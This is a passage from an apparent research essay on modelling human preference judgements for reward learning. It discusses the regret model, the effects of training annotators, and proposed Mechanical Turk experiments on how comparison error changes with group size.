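Most algorithms assume that people compare the points so far, in which case people should usually prefer the coins. An alternative, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the regret model, assumes that people judge how much worse the moves were than the best possible ones. They should then nearly always prefer driving towards the goal. If people judge this way, a learner that assumes they are comparing points would infer the wrong values for coins and moves. A third model assumes that people judge the vehicle by its prospects at the end, so it differs from the regret model when a good decision can have an unlucky outcome.

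The researchers tried three ways of making people's answers fit a chosen model more closely. Showing people the relevant totals worked well, but it requires knowing the values the learner is trying to find out. Training people to use one of the models also worked well. But when a follow-up experiment asked people to apply the training to a new task, their answers no longer fit one of the models, possibly because the procedure was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect for some models in some settings.

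Training should therefore make answers easier to interpret, as long as people can still draw on their own values. A person trained to follow a formula might apply it even where it conflicts with what they care about, and the learning algorithm would register only that the answers had become more consistent. People may also change their answers on their own. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators sometimes overrode their own judgement because they knew their answers would train a system.

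### Comparing several cases at once

The vehicle experiments are also relevant to k-comparisons. If people compare points, they choose between two stretches of behaviour by adding up the points from each move and deciding which total is larger. An earlier study by Knox and colleagues found that this model fitted people's choices less well than the regret model. People may therefore judge a sequence as a whole instead of adding up its parts. This isn't direct evidence about the nurse, because one move affects what the vehicle can do next, while a k-comparison assumes that decisions about different patients are independent.

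The seven tasks on Mechanical Turk involved only single items. The closest evidence for larger groups comes from the trial in which ten people compared cancer classifiers, and from person trade-offs. Neither shows how often people get such questions wrong, because there was no correct answer to check against.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* makes questions larger in a different way, by asking people to pick the best of m items. It cites a recommendation to show no more than seven options, because people can keep only a few in mind, and assumes that answers become noisier as m grows. With m fixed, the error falls in proportion to 1/n, so larger questions help by at most a constant factor. A k-comparison has only two options, but each can contain many patients, so we can't infer much about how large k can be from a limit on the number of options.

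Researchers could adapt the Mechanical Turk tasks to measure how the error rate changes with k, the number of items in each group. Workers could judge which of two groups of paragraphs contains more spelling mistakes, or which of two lists of journeys is longer in total, with one, three or ten items in each group. Because the correct totals are known, researchers could keep the difference between them the same as k changes. If they also varied the sizes of the individual items, they could see whether people add them up or judge each group by its most striking member. The nurse, for example, might weigh eight earaches against three cases of chest tightness, or might just notice that one group could include a heart attack.
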